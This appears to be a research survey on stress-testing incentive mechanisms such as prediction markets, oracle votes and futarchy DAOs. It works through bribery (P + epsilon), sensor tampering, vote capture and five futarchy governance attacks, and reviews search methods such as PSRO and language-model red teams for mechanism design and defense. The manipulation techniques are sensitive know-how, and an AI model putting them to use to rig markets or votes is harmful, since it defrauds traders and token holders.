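# Searching for unmodeled exploits in incentive mechanisms: open-ended search, language-model red teams and exploit bounties

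## What is an exploit outside the modeled action space?

An incentive mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into outcomes and payments, and is designed to reward useful behavior. In an auction, for example, the bids determine the winner and the price. An exploit is a strategy that profits its user while defeating the mechanism's purpose. Winning a painting at a low price is an exploit if the bidder paid rivals to stay away, but not if nobody else wanted it.

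To find exploits before the public does, designers often build a simulation in which artificial participants look for ways to profit. Each simulation has an action space, the set of moves a participant can make. Real participants can change their payoffs through many more channels: trading, reporting, altering the event, influencing the judge, wording the proposal, side payments, threats, false identities and attacks on the code. A simulation that offers only buying and selling covers only trading, so running it longer will never reveal an exploit that depends on a bribe.

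### Scoring rules, markets and votes

The simplest mechanism for getting honest forecasts pays a single person. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a reward or a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Brier's penalty is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that the true probability is $q$ expects a penalty of

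$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. A scoring rule is called proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the forecaster can do nothing except report $p$ and has no stake in anything beyond the score.

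A prediction market gets forecasts from a crowd. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a 30 percent forecast (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021, *Securities Based Decision Markets*). Some of these markets work as scoring rules. Each trader receives the score of the forecast after the trade minus the score of the forecast before it, and so earns by making the price a better forecast.

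A decision market, or futarchy, uses such prices to forecast what would follow from each option, with one market per option, and selects the option with the best forecast. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed running governments this way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on what that measure would be with and without a proposed policy. The policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare. If it passed, bets on welfare without it would be void, and vice versa.

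Theorists found early that voiding those bets can reward lying. If the rule always takes the option with the best forecast, a trader can sometimes earn more by trading to make one option look worse than they believe it is, which moves the choice toward another option where they have more to earn. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a fix in which the rule chooses partly at random, so that every option keeps some positive probability $\phi$, and payoffs on the chosen option are multiplied by $1/\phi$. An option with a 5 percent chance of being chosen then has its payoffs multiplied by twenty, and the trader's expected payoff is the same as in an ordinary prediction market. Lying in this way is inside the modeled action space because it is done entirely through trades, so a model made only of trades was enough to expose it.

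All these payments depend on someone establishing what happened. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, call this step settlement. Someone weighs the evidence against the market's rules and names the winning outcome, and the positions pay out. Some companies settle their own markets. On Polymarket, a large prediction-market platform, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it. If someone does, the dispute goes to UMA, a cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on the answer.

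UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the documentation of the voting system the project released in 2023, describes the incentives. Voters stake tokens, commit to their votes in secret and reveal them afterwards. At launch, a voter who missed a vote or voted wrongly lost 0.1 percent of the stake, and the voters on the correct side shared those tokens. "Wrongly" has to mean against the result, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the winning vote defines what the system treats as correct.

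Such a vote stays honest mostly because each voter expects the others to be honest. An answer that people pick because they expect others to pick it is called a Schelling point, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, argues that token votes often succeed because the truth is an obvious Schelling point. Voters can also have other interests. The Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* linked at least 60 percent of UMA's active voters over a year to Polymarket accounts, and found that in nearly one in five disputes at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

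### How a simulated stress test works

Suppose that a designer wants to know, before launch, whether voters in a system like this could profit by lying. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of work that answers such questions by simulation. Stripped down, the test goes like this:

1. Choose the players, for example 101 token holders.
2. List the actions open to a player. Call the list $A$. Here it has two entries, "vote 0" and "vote 1".
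3. Compute the payoffs. Run the simulator on combinations of actions, repeatedly if chance plays a part, and record what each player earns on average.
4. Hold the other players at the behavior that the designer intends, let one player try everything in $A$, and see whether anything pays better than the intended action.

If the search finds an exploit, the designer changes the rules and runs the test again. If it finds none, a thorough tester adds new strategies to the list and repeats the search. Much of the survey concerns how to choose those additions well.

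The fourth step produces a number, the player's measured gain from deviating:

$$\text{gain} = \max_{a \in A} u(a, \text{others}) - u(\text{intended}, \text{others})$$

Here $u$ is the payoff of the one player under test. The expression $u(a, \text{others})$ is what that player earns by taking action $a$ while everyone else does what the test has assigned to them, and $u(\text{intended}, \text{others})$ is what the same player earns by behaving as the designer hopes. The instruction $\max_{a \in A}$ picks out the most profitable action on the list. Since the intended action is on the list too, the gain cannot fall below zero. If it is zero for every player, nobody can profit by deviating alone, and game theorists call the situation a Nash equilibrium. (Wellman and colleagues call the gain "regret". If no player can gain more than some small amount, they speak of an approximate equilibrium,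 a useful notion when the payoffs come from noisy simulations.)

The result depends on $A$ and $u$, both of which the tester supplies. Wellman and colleagues caution that the tested game typically covers only some of the strategies the simulator allows, and that the simulator may only approximate the real situation. Adding actions to $A$ can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the measured gain is at best a lower bound on the true gain. Errors in $u$ are harder to reason about because they can make the measured gain too high or too low.

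### The P + epsilon attack

A bribery scheme from 2015 shows how badly a clean result can mislead. Andrew Miller came up with the scheme, and *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) works it out against SchellingCoin, a proposed voting mechanism of the same family as UMA's. Voters report whether a claim is true (1) or false (0). Each voter who sides with the majority earns a reward $P$, and everyone else earns nothing. Suppose the claim is false, so the honest vote is 0.

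| | You vote 0 (honest) | You vote 1 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote 0 | $P$ | 0 |
| Most others vote 1 | 0 | $P$ |

In the stress test on this table, the others vote honestly, which puts the player in the top row. The best entry there is $P$, which the intended action also earns, so the gain is $P - P = 0$. The game appears safe by a wide margin because a lone liar forfeits the whole reward. A careful tester would notice that the bottom row mirrors the top one, which makes universal lying an equilibrium too, but voters who expect honesty from each other have no reason to lie.

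Now an outsider makes a public and binding promise. Anyone who votes 1 will receive $P + \varepsilon$ from the outsider if the majority votes 0, where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is any small positive amount. If the majority votes 1, the outsider pays nothing. Only one cell changes:

| | You vote 0 (honest) | You vote 1 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote 0 | $P$ | $P + \varepsilon$ |
| Most others vote 1 | 0 | $P$ |

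If most others vote honestly, the false vote earns $P + \varepsilon$ and the honest vote earns $P$. If most others lie, the false vote earns $P$ and the honest vote earns nothing. If the others split exactly evenly, one's own vote makes the majority and either choice earns $P$. The false vote therefore never earns less than the honest one and usually earns more, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. A voter does not have to expect the attack to succeed. Even someone quite sure that it will fail has good reason to vote 1 and collect the bribe, because the attacker bears the risk of failure.

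Self-interested voters therefore all vote 1. Because the majority is then 1, the condition for the attacker's payment is not met, so the attacker owes nothing and the mechanism itself pays the lying voters their reward $P$.

Suppose there are 101 voters, the reward is 10 dollars and $\varepsilon$ is 1 dollar. If the attack fails, at most 50 voters are in the bribed minority, and the attacker owes each of them 11 dollars. The attacker must therefore be able to show 550 dollars, but gets all of it back if the attack works. The profit comes from trading the market's contracts. Liu and colleagues observe that once the true outcome of a market is clear, contracts on the losing side may trade near zero. An attacker could buy 10,000 of them at a cent each, for 100 dollars, and redeem them for 10,000 dollars after the vote goes the wrong way.

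For the second table, the formula gives a voter's gain of $(P + \varepsilon) - P = \varepsilon$. This is more of a warning than a gain of zero, but $\varepsilon$ can be as little as a cent, and a tester who tolerates small gains would ignore it. The model shows the full damage only if it includes the attacker as a player with its own payoff. In this example, the voters' action list was complete from the start, since they vote 0 or 1 in both tables. The first model left out the outsider, whose one move, a promise, changed payoffs that the tester had assumed were fixed.

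### How general the problem is

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) had already proved the general result in *K-Implementation*. They consider an outsider who cannot change a game's rules but can promise payments, and ask how much the outsider must pay to make each player's action in a chosen combination dominant. In a finite game where each player has at least two strategies, the cost is the sum of all players' deviation gains at that combination. This is the stress-test formula, with the outsider's chosen combination replacing the intended behavior. At an equilibrium every deviation gain is zero, so an outsider can impose any equilibrium for free, including one the designer wants to avoid. Universal lying is an equilibrium of SchellingCoin, which is enough for the attack to work. A tester could have found this from the first table, but only by considering bribes.

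The theorem requires that the outsider can see what the players did and that the players believe the promise. The second condition used to be hard to meet, since a briber who has already won has little reason to keep the promise. Buterin suggested that the briber could put a reputation at stake, use a trusted escrow service, or use a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed conditions). *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* describes working contracts of this kind, aimed at the validators who keep Ethereum's ledger. The briber deposits money with instructions, a validator submits cryptographic proof of having followed them, and the contract checks the proof and pays. Kleros' *cryptoeconomic deep dive doges on trial* describes P + epsilon attacks on a live pilot in which the attackers used smart contracts to guarantee the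 payment.

The attack may not work as smoothly as the table suggests. Buterin's conclusion assumes that altruists do not dominate the vote, and he concedes that such voting schemes may work in practice even though they are unsound in theory. Competition can also make the attack expensive. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* considers two bribers who want opposite results. The winner still pays nothing, but the loser must pay everyone who took the losing bribe, so raising an offer is risky for a briber who is unsure of winning.

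Changes to the voting game have mostly raised the amount the attacker must put up, while leaving the bribed vote as the dominant strategy. One idea is to let the next round of voting decide who earned the reward in this one, so that the attacker must corrupt every future round. Buterin objects that paying the bribe in full in some far-off round would make it worthwhile to go along in all the earlier ones. Another idea is to require a large deposit, which the minority forfeits when the vote is close. If each voter in the example deposited 1,000 dollars, the attacker would have to promise more than 1,010 dollars per voter and show that they had about 50,000 dollars instead of 550. That would deter small attackers, but a rich one would still get the money back. UMA's launch penalty, 0.1 percent of the stake, is a similar but much weaker deterrent. Voters could also agree to split their votes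 so that the truth stays ahead and some of them collect bribes, but each voter would then earn more by breaking the agreement and voting 1 every time.

Liu and colleagues instead propose a design in which anyone who thinks a vote came out wrong can post a bond and escalate it to a trusted reviewer, who can take the stake of those who voted falsely. This changes the bottom-right cell of the table from a reward to a loss, so an attacker would have to compensate voters even after winning. However, the design requires a reviewer whom everybody has to trust, which a token vote is supposed to make unnecessary.

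Models often leave out other actions besides bribes for votes. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, note that models of smart contracts usually limit players to the actions that the contract specifies. But players can also deploy "side contracts" that bind them to carry out a threat or a promise. Landis and Schwartzbach analyzed two published contracts for buying and selling goods that do nearly the same job. One withstands side contracts, but in the other a seller can use a side contract to force a buyer who has received the goods to reject the delivery anyway and lose the deposit. Checking the code against its specification would not reveal this attack, because the code meets the specification.

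A tester who has read Buterin can add an outsider with a P + epsilon promise to the model, and the test will then catch that promise. Every possible side contract is harder to test for. Landis and Schwartzbach show that an efficient procedure can decide whether a game withstands side contracts when it has two players who can see each other's moves. In general the problem is PSPACE-hard, and no efficient method is known for problems in that class. Side contracts are also only one channel for exploits, and one that has already been described.

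The alternative to a longer hand-written list of moves is a search that can find moves its designers did not list. There are three main ways to do this. Population-based and open-ended optimization develops new strategies against those it has already found, and some versions keep unusual strategies as well as profitable ones. Language-model agents can act as adversaries that write strategies in code, argue with other participants or attack the mechanism's software. Exploit bounties pay anyone who reports a working exploit. Polymarket pays up to 5 million dollars for critical flaws in its newest contracts, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

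## Which exploits do trading models of prediction and decision markets leave out?

The known exploits are a starting point for comparing search methods. Sorting them by channel shows which ones a given simulation can reach.

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) separates four kinds of conduct: moving the market price, changing the real-world event, interfering with the settlement, and trading on private information. Trading on private information may be illegal, but it tends to push the price toward the truth, so it is not usually an exploit in the sense used here. Interfering with the settlement is too broad a category because it includes both bribing voters and breaking into a smart contract, and simulating bribes will not reveal a way to break into the contract. The list below therefore uses narrower categories.

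| Channel | What a participant can do |
|---|---|
| Trading | Buy, sell or bet against contracts, in this market or a related one |
| Reporting | Submit a false or premature forecast, outcome or vote |
| Altering the event | Change what happens, or the instrument that records it |
| Influencing the judge | Sway whoever settles the market, or the evidence they rely on |
| Wording the proposal | Choose its terms, its omissions and its timing |
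| Side payments | Pay others to act differently, as in the P + epsilon attack |
| Threats | Promise harm unless others comply |
| False identities | Pose as several people, for example to get around a limit per person |
| Code | Make the software do something its designers did not intend |

Many exploits combine several of these. A model of a single market covers only part of the first row, but that part includes the misleading trades in decision markets described earlier.

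### Changing the event or its measurement

A simple simulation of a prediction market draws the outcome at random, whatever the traders do. Outside the simulation, a trader may be able to change the outcome, and Nechepurenko gives a formula for when that pays:

$$\text{net value} = N\,\Delta q - K - D - X$$

Here $N$ is the number of one-dollar contracts the trader holds and $\Delta q$ is how much the interference raises the chance of winning. $K$ is the direct cost of interfering, $D$ the expected cost of being caught, and $X$ the cost of building the position without moving the price too far. Suppose a $5,000 bribe to an athlete raises the chance of a result from 30 to 80 percent. For a trader with 20,000 contracts, the bribe adds $10,000 to the expected payout and is worth paying if $D$ and $X$ together come to less than $5,000. With 8,000 contracts, it adds only $4,000, which is less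 than the bribe itself. Borrowing money therefore makes interference more attractive, because the trader can hold a larger position while the bribe stays the same. Position limits can counter this, but only if the market can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

Bettors can get to a weather sensor more easily than to most athletes. In April 2026 Polymarket settled its contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from one station at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* (The Straits Times) reports that the temperature there was falling on the evening of April 15 when it jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees Celsius in 12 minutes, while the humidity plunged. The station had recorded a similar spike on April 6. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each day's total was more than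 double the usual. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that users won $14,000 and $20,000 by betting on 22 degrees.

France's weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. Members of a weather forum guessed that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed a cause when Kennedy and colleagues wrote. On April 19 Polymarket switched to readings from another Paris airport, but it still relied on a single site. However realistic its trading, a simulation could find an exploit like this only if it included an action that changes the reading itself, with a cost and a chance of detection.

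Bets on the price of Bitcoin can be open to a similar exploit that uses only trades. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies very short contracts that pay according to an asset's price at a set moment. It finds that traders who hold such a contract buy or sell the asset just before settlement to push its price to the winning side of the contract's threshold. They take money from other traders in the prediction market and also make the asset's price less informative. A simulation of the prediction market alone would miss this because it would take the asset's price as given. The simulation would also need to include the market for the asset, where the same participants can trade and the outcome is decided.

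Bettors can also pressure the people who report the news. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. This is his own claim, but bettors have a clear motive if a market's settlement depends on press reports. Trading models leave out messages to people who do not trade. To include them, a simulation would also need a model of how those people respond to pressure, which is much harder to write than a model of a thermometer.

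### Settling a market against the evidence

In March 2025, about $7 million had changed hands in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, someone proposed settling the market as Yes although no qualifying agreement existed. Someone else challenged the proposal, which sent the dispute to UMA's token holders, who voted to uphold Yes.

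Suspicion fell on a large holder of UMA tokens. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a news report from the time, says that an account called BornTooLate.eth held about 1.3 million tokens and voted Yes. Polymarket conceded that the result was unexpected and that the market had settled too soon but, according to Malwa (2025), denied that this was a "market failure" warranting refunds.

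It is less clear that this was an exploit than that the answer was wrong. UMA's supporters rejected the word "attack", and the same news report found no participant who seemed to have made a large profit. The early proposal is also weak evidence of bad intent, because more than half of the challenges in Liu and colleagues' data were to proposals made before the specified time. The case does show that a vote can settle a large market against public evidence, and that nothing in the system then corrects the result.

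A simulation that settles contracts on the true outcome could not produce this result. To do so, a simulation would need to let participants propose an outcome early and let voters with unequal stakes vote against the evidence. To show whether these actions are profitable, it would also need to let one participant hold both votes and contracts.

UMA relies partly on the value of its own token to deter false votes. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains, the token's value depends on people trusting the votes, so its holders have a reason to vote for the truth. Liu and colleagues object that the loss in token value is not tied to the gain from rigging a particular market. A voter with 1 percent of the tokens bears 1 percent of the fall in the tokens' total value, but keeps everything they win on their own contracts. Their proposed protocol accepts a market for voting only if controlling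 the vote would put at least as much stake at risk as someone could gain from a false settlement.

### A trading attack on a decision market

People have also attacked decision markets through ordinary trading. The best-known attempt, against MetaDAO, a project on the Solana blockchain, failed. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its treasury in smart contracts and lets the holders of its token decide how to use it. MetaDAO's holders decide by futarchy, with the price of its token, META, as the measure of success.

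Each proposal opens a pass market and a fail market in META. As in Hanson's scheme, trades stand only in the market that matches the decision. The proposal passes if META's average price over the trading period is high enough in the pass market relative to the fail market.

In MetaDAO's sixth proposal, Ben Hawkins asked to buy META from the treasury at far below the market price. According to MetaDAO's draft Q&A, he put around $250,000 into getting the proposal through, and "the market ultimately rebuffed him." This happened no later than February 2024, when Hawkins and 0xNallok made another offer to buy tokens in *Proposal 8*. By their figures, all the META in circulation was then worth about $10 million, so $250,000 was a lot of money for this market.

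MetaDAO's founder, known as Proph3t, explained the defense in *Revolutionizing Governance*, an episode of the podcast Behind The Screen with Gramajo. Hawkins bid up META in the pass market, and other holders sold to him. In an interview summarized in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Proph3t said the bids were twice the going price. Someone who sold one token to Hawkins could buy two with the proceeds if the proposal passed and the price returned to normal, and would get the token back if the proposal failed. This made selling attractive, and enough holders sold to keep the average price down.

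Hawkins did not necessarily lose the $250,000 when the proposal failed, because MetaDAO's rules canceled any purchases in the pass market and returned the money. Any trades in the fail market would have stood, but an attacker who trades only in the pass market risks little more than losing the use of the money for a few days. Profit may not have been the only aim, since MetaDAO links to a write-up by Hawkins about "stress-testing" the system.

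A trading simulation could have found this attack if it had included the proposer as a trader and counted the discounted tokens in the proposer's payoff. The case is good evidence that people will sell to someone who offers double the market price, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who overpays by 3 or 4 percent. A more conventional discount also failed in MetaDAO's market in October 2025, when two venture capital firms sought $6 million of META at about 30 percent off, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*.

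Proph3t concludes more broadly from how these markets work that anyone who wants to push through a harmful proposal must buy out its opponents at a premium. If that were always true, stealing from the treasury would be very expensive.

### Five ways to pass a bad proposal

The pseudonymous writer distbit disputes this in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026), which describes five attacks on futarchies of MetaDAO's type. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the post does not report any of the attacks happening. In every example, a proposal passes if the token trades at least 2 percent higher in the pass market than in the fail market. Below, "pass token" and "fail token" mean the token as traded in each market, and a fail token is worth $1.00 unless the attacker changes that.

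**Resistance-contingent delivery** is a promise to do useful work that the proposer keeps only if traders put up a fight. Suppose that a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a maker of digital wallets, which would cost the proposer $180,000 to do. The proposer offers to buy any number of pass tokens at $1.02, enough to clear the hurdle. If the work never gets done, a pass token is really worth $0.99, so the proposer loses $0.03 on each one. But the proposer can still decide to do the work, which makes the tokens worth what they cost. If skeptics sell $n$ tokens, the proposer's total cost is therefore

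$$\min(0.03\,n,\ 180{,}000).$$

If skeptics sell 4 million tokens, defending the price costs the proposer $120,000, which is less than the $180,000 cost of the work. The proposer therefore skips the work and makes $180,000, while an honest proposer would make $120,000. Above 6 million tokens, defending the price costs more than the work, so the proposer does the work. At 10 million, for example, the defense would cost $300,000. Skeptics also have less reason to sell than it seems, because if they sell enough to make the proposer do the work, the price they sold at turns out to be fair and they make nothing.

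A court could enforce an unconditional promise, but the proposer can word the proposal so that delivery is optional. A simulation of this attack would need to model more than trading, because the proposer chooses the terms beforehand and decides afterwards whether to do the work.

In **bag-holder extraction**, a proposer asks for $1 million for their own consulting company to do work the DAO does not need. The proposer buys pass tokens at $1.02 when they are really worth $0.98, losing $0.04 on each. Skeptics would have to sell the proposer 25 million tokens for these losses to use up the $1 million. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens and comes out $600,000 ahead.

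Many people hold a token because they think it is worth much more than its market price, so even those who dislike the proposal may refuse $1.02 for something worth $0.98 at market prices. This weakens Proph3t's argument, because the attacker has to buy out only the opponents who are willing to sell near the market price. Letting outsiders bet against the pass token would bring in more sellers, but they too have limited money and may be wrong about the proposal.

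Opponents also earn nothing from their pass-market trades if the proposal fails. A commenter on *Votes as buy orders*, which proposes a hybrid of token voting and futarchy, points out that traders therefore have no reason to tie up money opposing a bad proposal that has almost no chance of passing, so some bad proposals must get through.

This attack is the closest of the five to pure trading. A simulation could find it without adding new actions if the proposer receives the $1 million and the holders differ in how much they value the token. If every simulated trader sells as soon as the price exceeds $0.98, the attack will appear bound to fail.

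**Proposal convexity maximisation** exploits the difference between what a proposal causes and what its passing reveals. A proposer wants $600,000 for an advertising campaign, before anyone knows whether it will include a slot with a major exchange. With the slot the campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders, and without it $100,000. The chance of getting the slot is 20 percent, so the expected value is

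$$0.2 \times 1{,}200{,}000 + 0.8 \times 100{,}000 - 600{,}000 = -280{,}000 \text{ dollars.}$$

The DAO should turn this down. But a pass token pays off only if the proposal passes, and the proposal is more likely to pass if news arrives that the campaign has the slot. Traders therefore price the token mostly for that case, in which the campaign gains $600,000. In the example, this raises the pass token to $1.02, just enough to clear the hurdle, although it would be worth about $0.99 if the campaign were approved unconditionally. As distbit admits, the calculation overstates the price, because the same effect lets some campaigns without the slot pass, which lowers it.

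This can happen even when everyone trades honestly. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes the general argument that traders must price welfare *given* approval rather than welfare *caused by* approval, and that the problem would remain even if everyone were fully rational. The proposer chooses the timing, or adds uncertainty that the news will resolve while trading is open. A simulation that gives every proposal a fixed value can't represent either action.

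**Counter-manipulation deterrence** uses vagueness to deter opponents. A proposer asks for $750,000 for a package of trading services worth $150,000 and says that the details are confidential until approval. The proposer again keeps the price of the pass token at $1.02, and a skeptic considers selling a million tokens. If the package is as bad as it looks, the tokens are worth $0.994 and the skeptic makes $26,000. If the secret details are excellent, the tokens are worth $1.08 and the skeptic loses $60,000. A skeptic who gives the good version a 40 percent chance expects to lose $8,400 and does not sell, despite thinking that the proposal is probably bad. Selling is profitable on average only if the chance of the good version is below about 30 percent.

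Traders might learn to treat vagueness as a bad sign. According to distbit, that will not happen as long as enough good proposals are vague too, and the people making good proposals have a reason to be vague because they can buy pass tokens cheaply and reveal the details later. Trading simulations don't let proposers leave details out of the text. Modeling this exploit would require adding that action, along with simulated traders that can read the text and consider why details are missing.

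In **fail-branch sabotage**, the attacker threatens to lower the token's value if a proposal fails, and need not trade at all. For example, a firm that provides liquidity for the token, by standing ready to buy and sell it, asks for a $500,000 grant to continue services worth $100,000. Traders value a pass token at $0.99, which would normally be too low for the proposal to pass. But the firm threatens to withdraw if the proposal fails, which lowers the fail token to $0.965. The pass token now needs to be only 2% above that, at $0.965 \times 1.02 = \$0.984$, so the proposal passes. The firm gains $400,000 without having to carry out its threat.

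Both prices are accurate. A DAO known never to give in to threats would receive fewer of them, but a futarchy cannot adopt that policy because it must pick whichever option has the better price. A futarchy also rewards people for finding new ways to harm it. The attack requires a proposer who can do real damage and does not care about their reputation, which limits who can use it. To include the attack, a simulation would need an action that lets a participant commit to doing harm later, and other participants who believe the commitment.

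### Whether the defenses need a trusted reviewer

The post suggests a defense against each attack. Binding contracts would deal with optional delivery, and letting outsiders bet against pass tokens would make bag-holder extraction more expensive. To counter convexity, distbit proposes randomization. In most cases the DAO would follow the market's recommendation but cancel all the trades. In the rest, the trades would stand and chance would decide whether the proposal passed, so the market would no longer select the cases in which trades pay out. This resembles the random choice among options described earlier, which was meant for traders who misstate their beliefs. Here randomization is meant to correct prices that measure the wrong quantity even though traders are honest.

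Randomization does not detect loopholes in contracts, proposals that hide something important, or threats phrased as polite warnings. To address these, distbit wants people to review proposals before trading begins and penalize abuse. But reviewers can approve their own bad proposals and block other people's. Although distbit knows of no other defense against all five attacks, the post does not claim to prove that a reviewer is unavoidable.

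A reader replied that the problem may be more theoretical than practical. If a proposal that takes 2 percent of an organization's value can pass, traders will expect more like it and value the token much more than 2 percent lower. The reader said that if Kleros's cooperative hired someone at an inflated salary, the direct cost might be 1 or 2 percent, but the reader would value the token 5 to 10 percent lower. In the consulting example, if the pass token were worth $0.93 instead of $0.98, defending it would cost the attacker $0.09 per token, and skeptics would need to sell only 11 million tokens instead of 25 million.

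distbit answered that passing one bad proposal does not lower the bar for the next. It may reveal that the organization was already vulnerable, but randomization is meant to remove exactly this kind of inference from the price, so a DAO that uses it would lose much of the protection. Besides, a holder who values the token far above the market price may still not sell. The post's author thinks that the reply works better against sabotage. There the pass token clears the bar by less than a cent, so a slightly larger markdown would block the proposal, unless the attacker made a bigger threat.

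Neither side offers data on the size of this markdown beyond the reader's own reaction. Until someone measures it, the attacks described on paper are best treated as candidates that a search could try to reproduce, and the claim about reviewers as a challenge to find a better defense.

In a filing published by Blockworks, MetaDAO states that a shared wallet directed by a service company can upgrade MetaDAO's software and has some control over execution. A proposal can also pass its market and not take effect. Solana Compass' *ZINC blocks MetaDAO buyout proposal as governance dispute heads to private talks* describes a 2026 proposal to buy out holders of a token called ZKFG. The proposal passed its market, but nobody carried it out because it lacked escrow documents, left the transfer of intellectual property unclear and contained invalid instructions to the blockchain. The project behind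 the token resisted a revised version, and the two sides began private negotiations in June.

A later version passed. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take-private as ZKFG-008 passes* reports that it specified who would get the intellectual property and returned everyone's deposits if the buyer's money did not arrive in escrow within seven days. A trading simulation would have treated all three versions as the same buyout. To tell them apart, it would need participants who can draft terms, refuse to carry them out and bargain outside the market.

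## How does population-based search find new strategies, and what does it miss?

A tester can check a single vote by trying both options. A market is harder to check because participants act many times, and each chooses a strategy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation that might come up. A trader who can buy, sell or wait at each of 20 moments has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of moves, and even more strategies, since a strategy can react to what other traders do.

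Population-based search looks for good strategies without trying them all. It keeps a collection of strategies, the population, and repeatedly adds one that does well against those already there. The designers list the possible moves, and the search combines them into strategies. It can find an exploit that nobody had thought of, but only if the exploit consists entirely of listed moves.

### Growing a game one strategy at a time

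The stress test described earlier is a simple case of empirical game-theoretic analysis, which studies games through tables of simulated payoffs. At first, researchers mostly wrote the strategies themselves. For example, research groups submitted trading programs to the Trading Agent Competition. Wellman and colleagues describe how simulations of those programs helped explain why the 2003 contest was prone to ruinous price cutting.

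In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle method, which automates the choice of what to add. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, the strategy that earns most against given opponents. The method repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the strategies found so far against each other and record the average payoffs.
2. Solve this small game, which means finding an equilibrium. The solution is usually a mixture that gives each strategy a probability.
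3. Hold the opponents to that mixture and find the best response to it among all the strategies that the simulator allows.
4. Add the best response to the population and start again. Stop when no player's best response earns more than the equilibrium does.

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Two players each pick A, B or C, and the table shows what you win from your opponent.

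| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| You play B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| You play C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the population starts with A alone, so the small game's only solution is for both players to play A. Against A, strategy B wins 0.1 and C wins 3, so C is the best response and joins the population.

In the second round, the small game contains A and C. C beats A, so both players now play C. Against C, A loses 3, C breaks even and B wins 2, so the method adds B.

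With all three strategies in the table, the solution is for both players to play B. Against B, A loses 0.1 and C loses 2, so neither player can gain by deviating and the search stops. The most a player could gain by deviating was 3 at the start, 2 after the first round and 0 after the second.

B already beat A in the first round, but only by a small margin, and the search selected C instead. A tester who stopped there would have reported C as the flaw and missed B, which beats both A and C.

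The double oracle method needs an exact best response, which is out of reach in most realistic simulations. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, relaxes this. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, explain that PSRO estimates payoffs by simulation, accepts approximate best responses and lets the tester choose which mixture of opponents to train against. The new strategy is

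$$\pi_{\text{new}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma}\left[u(\pi, \pi')\right]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all strategies that the simulator allows, $\sigma$ is the mixture of opponents, and $u(\pi, \pi')$ is what strategy $\pi$ earns against $\pi'$. The expression gives the strategy with the highest average payoff against opponents drawn from $\sigma$. The usual way to find one is reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays many games and learns to favor the actions that earned more. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), language models write the new strategies as programs instead.

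For example, in a model of MetaDAO where proposers can trade, PSRO might first add a proposer who bids up the pass market, then a trader who sells to such bidders. The next proposer would have to profit despite those sellers, which is roughly the problem that bag-holder extraction solves.

Keeping old strategies matters in games like rock-paper-scissors. In self-play, a learner that trains only against its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. A population retains all three, and its solution is to play each a third of the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used such a population. Some of its members were "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the others rather than to play well overall.

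### What convergence guarantees

The double oracle method must eventually stop if the number of strategies is finite, because each round adds at least one new strategy. When it stops, it has found a Nash equilibrium of the full game, even if the population is small. But Bighashdel and colleagues point out that the population may have to grow until it includes every strategy, and that the number of rounds can be exponential in games with hidden information.

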